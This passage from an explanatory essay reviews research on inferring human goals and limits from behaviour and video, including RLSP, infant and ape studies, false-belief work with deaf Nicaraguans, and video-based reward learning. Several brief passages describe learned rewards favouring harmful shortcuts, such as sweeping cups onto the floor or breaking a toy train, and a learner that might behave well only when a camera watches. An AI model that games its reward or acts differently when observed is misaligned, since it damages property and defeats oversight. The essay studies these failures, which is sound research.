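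Some programmers would accept such false alarms. One approach in Liu and colleagues' survey treats all unfamiliar behavior as unsafe and lets the robot only combine behaviors it has seen. This approach doesn't require knowing anyone's reward function, but it would keep the robot from sweeping and may make it nearly useless at any new task.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

An observer can also infer people's limits from the state of a room they have used. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the shortest path. The robot can predict that it will break the vase, as AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) emphasizes, but its reward function doesn't penalize this. However, Alice has been living in the room and the vase is still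 intact. If a careless person had a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase on each trip, it would have only a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 trips, so Alice has probably been avoiding it.

Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), considers the possible histories that could have led to the present state s₀. For a reward function with weights θ, it computes

p(s₀|θ) = Σ p(history that ends in s₀|θ),

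on the assumption that Alice behaved roughly as a Boltzmann-rational agent would. It then adjusts θ to make the present state as probable as possible. Each adjustment is an average of the corrections that maximum-entropy IRL would make for each history, with more weight on the likelier histories. The robot maximizes the inferred reward plus a multiple of the one Alice specified, so it treats her request as incomplete.

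The researchers compared RLSP with a robot that followed only the specified reward, and with two that also avoided side effects in general. One was penalized for any change to the room's features, and the other for making states harder to reach.

| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the path | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
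| Avoid a moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Pick apples without a request | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Put a battery in the train without a request | Failed | Failed | Failed | Succeeded |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed |

The robot with the penalty for change broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. This literally satisfied a rule meant to prevent damage. RLSP avoided the train and also did useful things nobody requested. For example, it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice wanted apples.

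RLSP failed with the distant vase because Alice never had a reason to go near it, so its survival wasn't evidence of what she wanted. The rug in the corner posed the same problem. RLSP did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered histories in which the vase had been in her way. In that case, the robot walked around the vase.

RLSP also needs a rough estimate of how long Alice has been acting. If the estimate is too short, RLSP learns little, because many goals could explain one or two actions. If it is too long, RLSP still learns what to avoid but underestimates what she wants, since someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much. The programmers supplied the rules of the environment and features such as the number of broken vases. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the method to simulated robots by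 sampling histories backward from the observed state, but concludes that the state can't fully replace other information about the reward.

AIhub's example of a house of cards is an even better comparison for the half-written letter. Nobody builds a house of cards by accident, so its existence shows that somebody cared about it. The same is true of half a page of neat handwriting, and a robot that can't read could learn how much work it takes by watching people write. But a discarded draft takes just as much work, so the effort only shows that somebody wanted the letter when they wrote it.

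The rewards that RLSP infers usually favor keeping the room as it is, while most requests ask for a change. If two cups and a letter have sat on a table all afternoon, that is evidence for leaving the cups there as well as for keeping the letter dry. Shah and colleagues balance the inferred reward against the reward for the request with a weight they tune by hand, and suggest that a robot could tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what she wants.

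### Limits that leave no evidence

The third premise therefore holds for an important class of limits, those that people respect to their own disadvantage when they could have done otherwise. Many of the limits that matter most for capable machines are not in this class.

A strong robot might clear a heavy dining table by tipping it, which people can't do. If the learner's model wrongly assumes that people could tip the table, the fact that they don't looks like evidence of a rule against it. If the model correctly excludes tipping, their behavior gives no information about whether the robot should do it. Scobee and Sastry's definition of a constraint covers both a speed limit and an engine's maximum acceleration, because either can explain why a car never does something. The difference matters for a robot with a better engine, which should still obey the speed limit. As robots gain abilities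 that people lack, human behavior gives evidence about a smaller share of what robots can do.

Rare harms are also difficult because recordings may not contain any. If a way of stacking cups causes no accident on 1,000 recorded evenings, the true accident rate could be as high as 0.3% per evening, since even at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. In a million homes, that would mean 3,000 accidents a night. Precautions are much more common than accidents, though. People turn pan handles away from the edge of the stove every day, and because this takes a little effort, footage can show that they are avoiding something even if no pan ever falls. (Infants, too, seem to take danger into account when they watch others act.) A learner would still have to work out what the precaution is for. It also wouldn't see precautions against things that nobody is tempted to do, such as drying a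 letter in the oven.

Punishment creates a different ambiguity. A driver who slows down near a speed camera may care about other people's safety or only about the fine. If a program learns only to avoid the fine, nothing will make it slow down in a car that nobody can fine. It could instead learn never to speed, which is safer but may be wrong about the driver's motive. Footage from roads without cameras, or of people who think nobody is watching, would help distinguish the two motives. But the program might conclude that the aim is to avoid getting caught, which is worse because it would then behave well only in front of a camera.

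People care about outcomes they have never had a chance to bring about or prevent. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Everyone wants it there, but its presence isn't due to human action, so RLSP wouldn't infer the preference. New abilities create the same problem. A robot might be able to finish its owner's letter in the owner's handwriting and mail it. Most owners would be appalled, but no footage shows people refraining from this, because hardly anyone could have done it convincingly.

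### Promises, roles and reward functions

A learner also needs a way to represent the limits it finds. The reward view holds that a reward function is enough. This view is usually stated as the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the requirements a person's goals must meet for the hypothesis to be true, without accepting or rejecting it outright.

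In support of the reward view, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that any fixed policy that ignores the past has a reward function that produces it. However, that function may reward only copying the owner, which gives no guidance in a kitchen where the owner has never been. A sum of rewards can rank possible outcomes as a person would only if the person's preferences satisfy an additivity condition beyond the usual axioms of rational choice.

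*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no standard reward function, which depends only on the current step, can express certain tasks. Suppose, for example, that a robot sets two places at a table and may put the forks on the left or on the right, as long as both places match. Each place earns a reward that depends only on where its own fork goes. If left-left and right-right both earn the maximum total M, then the two mismatched arrangements earn 2M between them, because they use the same four placements. Neither can earn more than M, so each earns exactly M, and the robot has no reason to make the places match. The problem disappears if the state at the second place includes what the robot did at the first.

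Promises depend on the past in the same way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that reward functions can't easily express the wish to keep a promise unless someone engineers the features carefully. If the owner promises on Monday to return a neighbor's bowl by Friday, and it rains on Friday, the owner walks over in the rain because of the promise. A programmer could represent that promise by adding "bowl promised" to the state or by using a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and deadlines. Learning promises from silent footage is much harder, because the learner would see only two people talking and, four days later, one of them carrying a bowl through the rain. Without the concept of a promise, it might infer that the owner likes walking in the rain.

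Richer representations also make learning harder. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If the value of an outcome can depend on the whole history, a function that assigns 1 to only this sequence of purchases fits perfectly, but a robot can't use it to work out what to buy next week. Learning with a representation flexible enough for promises therefore requires stronger assumptions about which promises people are likely to make.

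Their second objection is that a single number has to rank every pair of options. Someone choosing between living in a democracy at risk of severe poverty and living securely in a country without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that a reward function cannot encode goals that allow for such incomparable options. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which rewards can express tasks with several objectives or with particular attitudes to risk.

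These objections matter less for clearing a dinner table than for a person's life as a whole. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, and clearing a table mostly seems to be such a task. Even then, what someone may move depends on their role. A waiter may clear a stranger's plate, a parent may take a knife from a child's hand, and a guest shouldn't move the host's letters. A robot that learned from all three would also need a way to determine whose role is closest to its own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow the norms of their role, and that a general assistant aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of simply matching its user's preferences.

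That ideal relies on concepts such as helpfulness, which can't be defined by any visible feature of an action. To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer must estimate what the other person wanted and decide whether the action served it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system could in principle infer such concepts from people's decisions, but they warn that decisions alone might contain too little information, and suggest language models as a better source. The warning is somewhat credible because Zhi-Xuan also led the work on SIPS, one of the best methods for inferring goals from behavior. But it is still a conjecture, and nobody has tested it on footage of people helping one another.

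A robot that acts on what it has learned will also change the behavior it learns from. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so a system can appear to satisfy people when it has changed what they want. This could happen without anyone speaking. After a robot ruins a few letters, the owner may start writing them at the office, and every later recording will show a household where nobody leaves letters on the table.

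## What people and animals understand about purposes without language

Within their first year, before they can talk, infants start to treat other people's movements as attempts to reach something, although nobody gives them a list of goals or a reward function. They are therefore the best available evidence on the first two premises of the hopeful argument, that behavior carries enough information about purposes and that a learner can extract it from perception alone. Apes, and deaf adults who grew up without a shared language, provide further evidence.

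### Hands, barriers and trenches

Psychologists can't ask infants what they think, so they measure how long infants look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant watches the same kind of event until bored, then sees two new outcomes. If the infant looks longer at one of them, the infant probably expected that outcome less.

Robson and Kuhlmeier (2016), in *Infants’ Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, describe a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward with infants of 6 and 9 months. The infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects on a table until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the objects. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other object than when it reached to the new place for the same object. They had apparently noticed which object the hand was after, and not just where it went. Later studies found the same in 5-month-olds,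 with mixed results at younger ages. Infants also don't assume that two people share a goal. The same caution would be useful for a household robot, since one person may care about something that the others don't.

Laboratories have reported conflicting results on whether infants under a year old look at the right object before the hand reaches it.

In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues tested whether 12-month-olds expect others to move efficiently. In this design, as summarized in *Dangerous Ground* (Liu, Pepe and colleagues, 2022), an agent first moves in a curve over a barrier to reach its goal. The barrier then disappears, and the agent either repeats the curve or goes straight. Infants look longer at the curve even though they have already seen it many times, presumably because the detour is now unnecessary. The adults in Baker and colleagues' maze study reasoned similarly about the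 dot that ignored a gap in the wall.

Infants can also use effort to work out how much someone wants a goal. In earlier experiments by Liu and colleagues, 10-month-olds watched an agent that would cross a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one goal, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach another. If crossing the barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, the first goal is worth between 1 and 2 units to the agent, and the second between 2 and 3. When the agent could later reach both goals equally easily, the infants looked longer if it chose the first. They responded similarly when the obstacle was a steep ramp or a wide gap, so they were probably tracking effort in general rather than one kind of movement.

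*Dangerous Ground* tested danger instead of effort. It showed infants aged 12 to 15 months an animated agent that jumped over trenches of different depths. All the jumps were identical and successful, so the trenches differed only in how far the agent would have fallen. In the first experiment, the agent jumped a deeper trench to reach one goal than to reach the other, and then chose between the two goals with no trench in the way. In the other two experiments, it chose between jumping a deep trench and a shallow one.

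| What the infants watched | Infants | Looking time, expected choice | Looking time, unexpected choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two goals, after more danger for one of them | 32 | 21.5 seconds | 24.6 seconds |
| A choice between a shallow and a deep trench | 30 | 21.6 seconds | 26.5 seconds |
| The same choice, with a soft ball in the introduction | 42 | 17.6 seconds | 22.4 seconds |

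When a star hovered over each trench and no agent was present, the infants did not look longer at the deep trench, so its depth alone did not hold their attention. The third experiment used a soft ball because the infants in the first two had seen a ball shatter at the bottom of a deep trench and might have learned to dislike deep trenches from that. The soft ball was squashed for a moment and then regained its shape, and the infants still looked longer at the more dangerous choice.

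The agent never fell, so the infants were responding to what would have happened if a jump had failed. The 102 infants tested at 10 months did not pass these tests consistently. Liu and colleagues chose older infants for the main experiments because they have more experience of walking and falling, though much else also changes between 10 and 13 months.

### Failed attempts and refusals

When an action succeeds, the goal and the result are the same, so an observer who seems to understand the goal may only have noticed the result. *Unwilling or unable?*, a study of dogs, explains that researchers therefore use failures and accidents. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-olds watched an adult try to pull a toy dumbbell apart and fail because a hand slipped off the end. When the children got the toy, they usually pulled it apart, although they had never seen anyone do so. Children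 were much less likely to do this after watching a mechanical device make the same movements.

Apes also seem to distinguish between what people do and what they are trying to do. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment by Josep Call and colleagues in which a person repeatedly gave a chimpanzee food through a glass panel, but on some trials did not. Sometimes the person was unwilling, and stared at the food, ate it or teased the chimpanzee with it, and sometimes they were unable, for example because they clumsily dropped it. The researchers matched each kind of refusal with two kinds of failure in which the food moved in much the same way and the person looked in the same direction. The chimpanzees gestured more and left sooner when the person was unwilling, so they were probably reacting to more than the movement of the food.

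Related tests have given less consistent results. *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’*, a study of macaques, reviews an experiment in which a person marked one box on purpose and dropped the marker on another by accident. Young children, chimpanzees and orangutans all preferred the box marked on purpose, but a similar experiment found no such preference in chimpanzees.

These tests involve only what someone is doing at the moment. *Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* separates the intention behind a current action from a prior intention, which commits someone to doing something later, such as walking the dog tomorrow. The half-written letter involves a prior intention because its owner means to come back to it but isn't working on it now. A child who finishes pulling a dumbbell apart saw the attempt a few seconds earlier, but a robot that finds the letter has to recognize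 an attempt that stopped yesterday and may continue next week.

### Do infants prefer helpers?

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed infants one character helping a climber up a hill and another pushing the climber back down. They reported that the infants preferred to reach for the helper. If this finding holds, then before they can speak, infants can recognize a goal and judge others by whether they serve it. A robot would need a similar ability to learn what helping is.

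Two later studies did not reproduce the finding. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance. A much larger retest in 37 laboratories, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, also found evidence against the preference in the hill scene. The effect may be weaker than the original study suggested, appear at a later age, or not exist.

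McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, look back on ten years of such joint studies and caution that a null result is hard to interpret. The infants may have had no preference, the hill scene may be a poor test, or the pandemic may have affected the results. Infants might also understand who helped but not care. A July 2026 study, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, did find a preference, but it used a scene with a ball and measured looking instead of reaching. The preference is too uncertain to support any conclusion about machines.

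McMillan and colleagues also point out that longer looking can mean interest or confusion as well as surprise, which applies to the goal studies too. Woodward's and Gergely's findings are better supported, though, because other researchers have reproduced them in many variations of the experiments.

### When people are wrong about the world

Attributing a goal to someone means working out what they are trying to bring about, while attributing a belief means working out what they think is already the case. The difference matters when the belief is false. Suppose the robot moves the half-written letter from the table to the desk while its owner is out. An observer that attributes only goals expects the owner to go to the desk, because the letter is there, but one that also attributes beliefs expects the owner to look on the table first.

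Children can generally answer questions about such false beliefs from age four or five, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025). Some researchers have claimed much earlier success based on where children look. In an influential 2007 study, 25-month-olds seemed to look in advance at the place where a mistaken person would search.

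Others have repeatedly failed to reproduce this. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, tested 48 two- and three-year-olds and then 78 children of the same age as those in the original study. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, included two of the original authors and followed the original procedure as closely as possible. Only about half of their 160 toddlers looked ahead to where the person was about to act, even when predicting this didn't require considering the person's beliefs. The test therefore may not measure belief attribution.

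Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, gave participants an easier task, distinguishing someone who knows a fact from someone who doesn't. The 703 adults looked ahead differently in the two cases, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not. In pilot studies, toddlers had looked ahead to a person's goal. Attributing a goal to someone seems easier than working out what they know.

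### Fake cookies and a key in a matchbox

Toddlers may not have watched people for long enough to understand false beliefs. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied four deaf Nicaraguans, aged 26 to 35, who had never learned a spoken or signed language. They lived among hearing people and communicated in homesign, a system of gestures that each had developed and that their families only partly shared. By the age of 30, someone who is awake for 16 hours a day has had about 175,000 hours to watch others.

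Gagne and Coppola compared them with six deaf adults and eight hearing Spanish speakers. The deaf adults had belonged to the first group of children to create Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged at a school in Managua around 1980. The Spanish speakers had little or no schooling.

The homesigners were good at working out what other people see. They could all tell which picture was facing the experimenter when two pictures stood back to back. As a group, they were also about as good as the others at choosing the photograph that showed how a mug or a toy truck looked from the experimenter's side. They also understood that a photograph can be out of date. The experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair, laid it face down before the picture appeared, and replaced the duck with a truck. All four homesigners knew that the photograph would show the duck.

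The false-belief tests used very little language. Each participant first chose the plate with the most cookies, only to discover that the cookies were fake, and tried to light a candle or a cigarette with a matchbox that turned out to contain a key. A newcomer then faced the same choices, and the participant earned money for correctly predicting that the newcomer would make the same mistakes.

| Group | Predicted the mistake about the cookies | Predicted the mistake about the matchbox |
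|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real cookies and match the matchbox with a lock, as though the newcomer knew what they knew, so they weren't guessing. Once the newcomer had discovered each trick, the homesigners predicted the next choice correctly. Gagne and Coppola conclude that, without a shared language, a lifetime of watching others does not lead to an understanding of false beliefs.

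That conclusion is based on four people. Half of the participants in the other two groups passed the cookie test. If homesigners were just as likely to pass it, all four would fail about one time in 16. Language also can't be enough to pass the test, because the Spanish speakers had heard it all their lives and half of them failed. Gagne and Coppola mention that the experimenters could hear, which may be another problem. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have assumed that the newcomer knew about the trick.

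The test also required an explicit prediction. Eye tracking might show that homesigners expect the mistake even if they don't predict it on paper, and The Transmitter makes the same point about earlier research on deaf adults in Nicaragua. But such measures have replicated badly in toddlers, so the result might not settle much.

### What language seems to add

Earlier evidence from Nicaragua came from people who did share a language. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, followed deaf signers for two years. In one test, described in Scientific American, a boy puts a toy under a bed and leaves, another boy moves it, and the participant picks the picture that should come next. The first signers, whose language had few words for "know" and "think", passed less often than those who had learned a later, richer version. They learned more of these words over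 the two years and improved, though not on every kind of false-belief test. Experience alone had little effect. Five of Gagne and Coppola's six signers had taken the cookie and matchbox tests about ten years earlier and did no better the second time.

Deaf children who learn to sign late show a similar delay. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews a study that gave children three false-belief tests. Late signers, whose average age was nine, passed an average of 1.44 tests. Deaf children from signing homes, who were about a year older, passed 2.73, and hearing preschoolers passed 2.52. Deaf children with late access to language have also done worse on wordless eye-tracking tests, but these studies were small and, like the disputed toddler studies, relied on where children looked.

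Deaf children who learn sign language late might understand beliefs but struggle with the wording of tests about them. To find out, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children*, scanned the brains of 33 fluent signers aged 4 to 12 as they watched stories in American Sign Language. Twelve of the children had first encountered sign language late, some as late as age 7. As children grow up, a region called the right temporoparietal junction comes to respond mainly to stories about what people think and feel, and less to other facts about them. In the late signers, this region was less selective than in other signing children of their age and resembled that of younger children. This suggests that language affects how children come to think about minds as well as how they handle test questions.

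However, the late signers correctly answered 80% of the false-belief questions in sign language, almost the same as the native signers' 82%. Late exposure may therefore delay this ability rather than prevent it. The gap was larger on questions about moral judgment, where late signers scored 70% and native signers 91%. In a version of the test with very little language, the two groups' moral scores were about equal.

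*False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 35 deaf Peruvians aged 6 to 22. The results are less clear-cut than the title. Thirty-four participants passed the photograph test, but only seven passed the cookie test and 11 the matchbox test. Older participants with more years of language were more likely to pass the cookie test, but language experience didn't predict who passed the matchbox test.

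De Villiers and de Villiers suggest that language matters for understanding false beliefs because it can place a false statement inside a true one. For example, "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam baked nothing. Pictures can't easily do this, or even express that something is absent. In their study of 258 children aged three to five, understanding such sentences was the main direct influence on false-belief reasoning by the last round of tests. Vocabulary and the ability to suppress an obvious wrong answer also contributed. The link is much weaker among children who speak Cantonese, so this kind of grammar may be one route among several.

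A machine can represent a false belief without grammar. The model of the hungry student and the food trucks did so with probabilities, but its programmers had built in the assumptions that people have beliefs and that these depend on what people see. A system given only footage would have to learn this from the footage, and this step seems to have been the hardest for the homesigners.

### What carries over to machines

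The infant studies support the weaker version of the first premise, in which the observer already knows something about how people plan, as infants very likely do thanks to evolution. They support the second premise less, because infants act as well as perceive. Robson and Kuhlmeier describe an experiment with 3-month-olds, who can't yet reach and grasp well. Those who had played with mittens that stuck to toys passed a version of Woodward's test. Infants without this practice did not, and in a later study neither did infants who had only briefly watched someone else use the mittens. The results were similar for 10-month-olds who learned to pull a toy closer with a cane.

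Longer experience may make up for some of this. In *The Impact of Action Effects on Infants' Predictive Gaze Shifts*, Adam, Gumbsch and colleagues (2021) showed 124 infants a mechanical claw that grasped a toy. The 7-month-olds didn't look ahead to the toy, the 11-month-olds did so only if the claw also lifted it, and the 18-month-olds did so either way. The researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the infants' growing experience with their hands and with tools, but the older infants had also watched people for longer. Infants can attribute goals to animated shapes and to movements that no human body could make, so they don't need to have performed an action to understand its goal.

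Infants also have caregivers who respond to them. Many of the purposeful actions a young baby sees, such as feeding and dressing, are directed at the baby. By 2 months, infants adjust their posture when their mother is about to pick them up. At 14 months, infants recognize a person's goal better if they have interacted with that person than if they have only watched the person with someone else. *Developmental pathways for social understanding* found that interaction with parents predicted how infants responded to intentional actions, which in turn predicted their understanding of minds at age four. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the interaction caused the understanding. A system trained on recordings has no such interaction, so the people in the video can't correct it when it misreads a gesture.

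A machine might compensate by watching far more footage than any child could. The homesigners give reason to doubt this, since they had decades of observation, bodies, and families who responded to them. But four people can't establish a limit even for humans, and a programmer can give a machine a way to represent beliefs before it starts watching. The safest inference is that goals are easier to learn from behavior than beliefs are. Researchers have already begun giving machines versions of the infant tests.

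## Learning goals from video that records no actions

Behavioral cloning and inverse reinforcement learning both need a record of the demonstrator's actions, which ordinary video lacks. A robot could watch far more people clear tables on video than will ever demonstrate the task for it, but to learn from the videos it would first have to infer the missing actions.

### What the camera leaves out

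Suppose a phone on a shelf records the owner clearing the table. The video shows a cup rising but not how hard the owner's fingers press on it, and a robot needs commands of that kind to move. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024), a survey, notes that raw video also lacks labels for rewards, goals and the ends of tasks. Nothing in the clip marks the bare table, rather than the walk to the sink, as the goal.

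The phone also films from a different viewpoint than the owner's. The owner can see that one cup is still half full and so carries it slowly, but the video filmed from the shelf doesn't show the reason. The food-truck model could account for what the student saw because its programmers gave it a map of the campus, but a video doesn't include one.

The robot's gripper also can't copy the owner's hands closely. According to the survey, people in videos may do things that are inefficient or irrelevant for a robot, and some useful tasks rarely appear on the internet.

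### Guessing the missing actions

An inverse dynamics model takes two consecutive frames and estimates the action that happened between them. A robot can train such a model on its own movements, because it knows which commands it sent. If the gripper holds a cup in one frame and is 5 centimeters higher in the next, the model should output a command to raise the arm by 5 centimeters. The robot then uses the model to label a demonstrator's video with actions and learns to imitate them. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a reliable model needs a lot of the robot's own experience, covering the situations in the demonstrations. For example, if the robot has never held a cup, the model will estimate actions poorly in a video of someone lifting one.

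Latent actions postpone the need for commands. A latent action is a short code that stands in for the action nobody recorded. One network infers the code z from two consecutive frames, o and o′, and a second network tries to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and the code:

z = f(o, o′), ô′ = g(o, z).

Training minimizes ‖o′ − ô′‖², the squared difference between the real later frame and the reconstruction. The code is too short to hold a whole frame, so it should contain only what changed. *Segment to Focus* (2026) describes the usual next steps. The trained network labels all the video with codes, a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame, and a decoder learns, from a small set of recordings with real actions, to turn codes into commands.

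But much of what changes between two frames has nothing to do with the action. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) shows that a simplified, linear latent action model behaves like principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which data vary most. If the owner wears the camera, turning their head shifts the whole picture, while lifting a cup changes only a small patch of it, so the code may describe the head movement instead of the lift.

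Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, in the linear case, the best-scoring code always includes some of this irrelevant change when the change varies enough. They also tested a real model on pairs of videos in which two different robots made the same movement. They inferred a code from the first robot's current frame and the second robot's next frame, then asked for a prediction from the first robot's current frame. If the code held only the movement, the prediction would show the first robot, but it looked like the second, so the code also contained information about the next frame's appearance.

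In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), adding real action labels to 2.5% of the data during the first stage improved later performance by a factor of 4.2 on average. Lee and colleagues explain that labels push the model toward giving the same action the same code regardless of the background. An image encoder that reacts less to backgrounds also helps.

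Messy footage can still be useful. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trained a world model, which predicts how a scene will develop, on natural videos in which the bodies differ. A small controller then mapped known robot actions to the model's latent actions, and the system planned movements nearly as well as models trained on labeled data from the robot's own domain. The latent actions also captured changes that a robot arm cannot make, such as somebody walking into the frame. But because they describe only how a scene changes, they do not distinguish an owner lifting a cup to wash it from one lifting it to drink.

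### Movements that different bodies share

Another remedy is to describe a movement in a way that doesn't depend on who makes it. A cup travels along much the same path in a hand as in a gripper. *AMPLIFY* (Collins, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) places a grid of 400 points on each frame and tracks them through the next 16 frames. One network learns from any video to predict how the points will move. A second learns from robot recordings to turn the predicted motion into commands. Adding human videos without action labels improved the robot's performance by a factor of 1.4 on average.

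*Learning Skills from Action-Free Videos* (Fang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) uses optical flow, which measures how each part of the picture shifts between frames, and groups recurring patterns of flow into skills.

Both systems get the goal from text. The first network in AMPLIFY receives a written description of the task along with the picture, and Fang and colleagues' videos come paired with descriptions. The robot learns from the footage only how things move when people do a task, so a robot without language needs another way to get the goal from the video.

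### Treating later frames as closer to the goal

One clue needs no labels at all. In a video of someone succeeding at a task, later frames are generally closer to success. TimeRewarder turns this into a reward. It takes two frames, numbered u and v, from a video with T frames and learns to predict

d = (v − u) / (T − 1).

The model learns to predict the signed distance between two frames of a video, which is 1 from the first frame to the last and −1 from the last to the first. Training uses pairs in both orders, so successful videos played backward serve as examples of failure. It also favors pairs of frames that are close together, so that the model learns to recognize small steps. When a robot later practices the task, its reward at each moment is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one.

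Liu and colleagues tested this on ten simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a basketball in a basket, with 100 videos of a scripted robot for each. After 200,000 steps of practice per task, the robot succeeded almost every time on nine tasks. TimeRewarder also beat the simulator's hand-written reward on nine tasks, probably because that reward gives little guidance before the robot touches anything. TimeRewarder also detected some fake progress. When a robot mimed opening a window without touching the handle, TimeRewarder didn't raise its score, though two competing methods did.

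For three of the tasks, the researchers filmed people and combined 20 of those videos with a single robot video. Either source alone gave low success rates, but the two together worked much better. The image network had been trained on captioned pictures, so the main results aren't free of text. A version trained from scratch did worse but still beat the two rival methods, so the approach doesn't depend on captions.

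The method depends on someone defining success. In the main experiments, the robot also received a bonus when the simulator registered that the task was done. Without that bonus, it made partial progress but never finished a task with the same amount of practice.

The stated weakness is back-and-forth motion. A hand reaching toward a drawer to open it can look the same as a hand withdrawing after putting something inside. If the first moment is 4 steps from the end and the second is 1 step from it, a model that sees one frame at a time will estimate the average, 2.5, for both. Liu and colleagues propose showing the model several recent frames, which should solve this problem.

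We can apply the method to the table with the cups and the letter. The owner's videos last 60 seconds, at one frame per second, and show only the tabletop. If TimeRewarder has learned to estimate progress from how much is left on the table, clearing it completely earns 1 point in total, however the robot does it. Liu and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step, which gives the following totals.

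| Way of clearing the table | Seconds | Reward per second | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the cups to the sink and the letter to the desk | 60 | 0.017 | 0.75 |
| Dump the cups and the letter in the sink | 30 | 0.033 | 0.87 |
| Sweep everything onto the floor | 5 | 0.200 | 0.98 |

Sweeping gets the highest reward, and a success bonus for a bare table would widen the gap, because sweeping clears the table soonest. The reward measures how much the view resembles a later stage of the owner's evening. It has no term for keeping the cups whole or the paper dry. The backward videos don't add one, because they show somebody putting cups back on the table, and nothing the owner did looks like smashing a cup when played in reverse.

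A real network might instead give a sweep a low score, because cups in midair look unlike anything in its training videos. But nobody has trained it to do so, and learned rewards can score strange behavior highly, as the robot with the spoon behind the head showed. A wider shot that includes the floor would help with the cups, but the letter in the sink would still be hard to spot.

The method also wrongly equates elapsed time with progress. If the owner spends 20 seconds of a one-minute video on the phone, the method counts the call as a third of the progress toward a bare table.

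### Planning toward a photograph

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* learns how scenes change before it learns about any particular robot. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained an encoder, a network that turns video into a grid of numerical features, on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels or captions. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict the features of the hidden parts from the rest. Predicting features instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. The features also worked well for predicting what people in kitchens will do next.

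The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a smaller network, with 300 million parameters, to predict how a scene's features change when a robot arm moves. They trained it on under 62 hours of robot video and the gripper's position in each frame. The recordings included failures, and the network received no information about which task each one showed or whether the robot succeeded.

To use the system, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts where each would lead, and scores it by

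E = ‖predicted features − features of the goal image‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences. It samples again around the best candidates, repeats this several times, makes the first move of the winning plan, and then looks at the scene and starts over. Each move takes about 16 seconds to compute.

Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which was trained by behavioral cloning and also received goal images. The table shows average success over ten trials in each laboratory.

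| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it somewhere | 65% | 10% |

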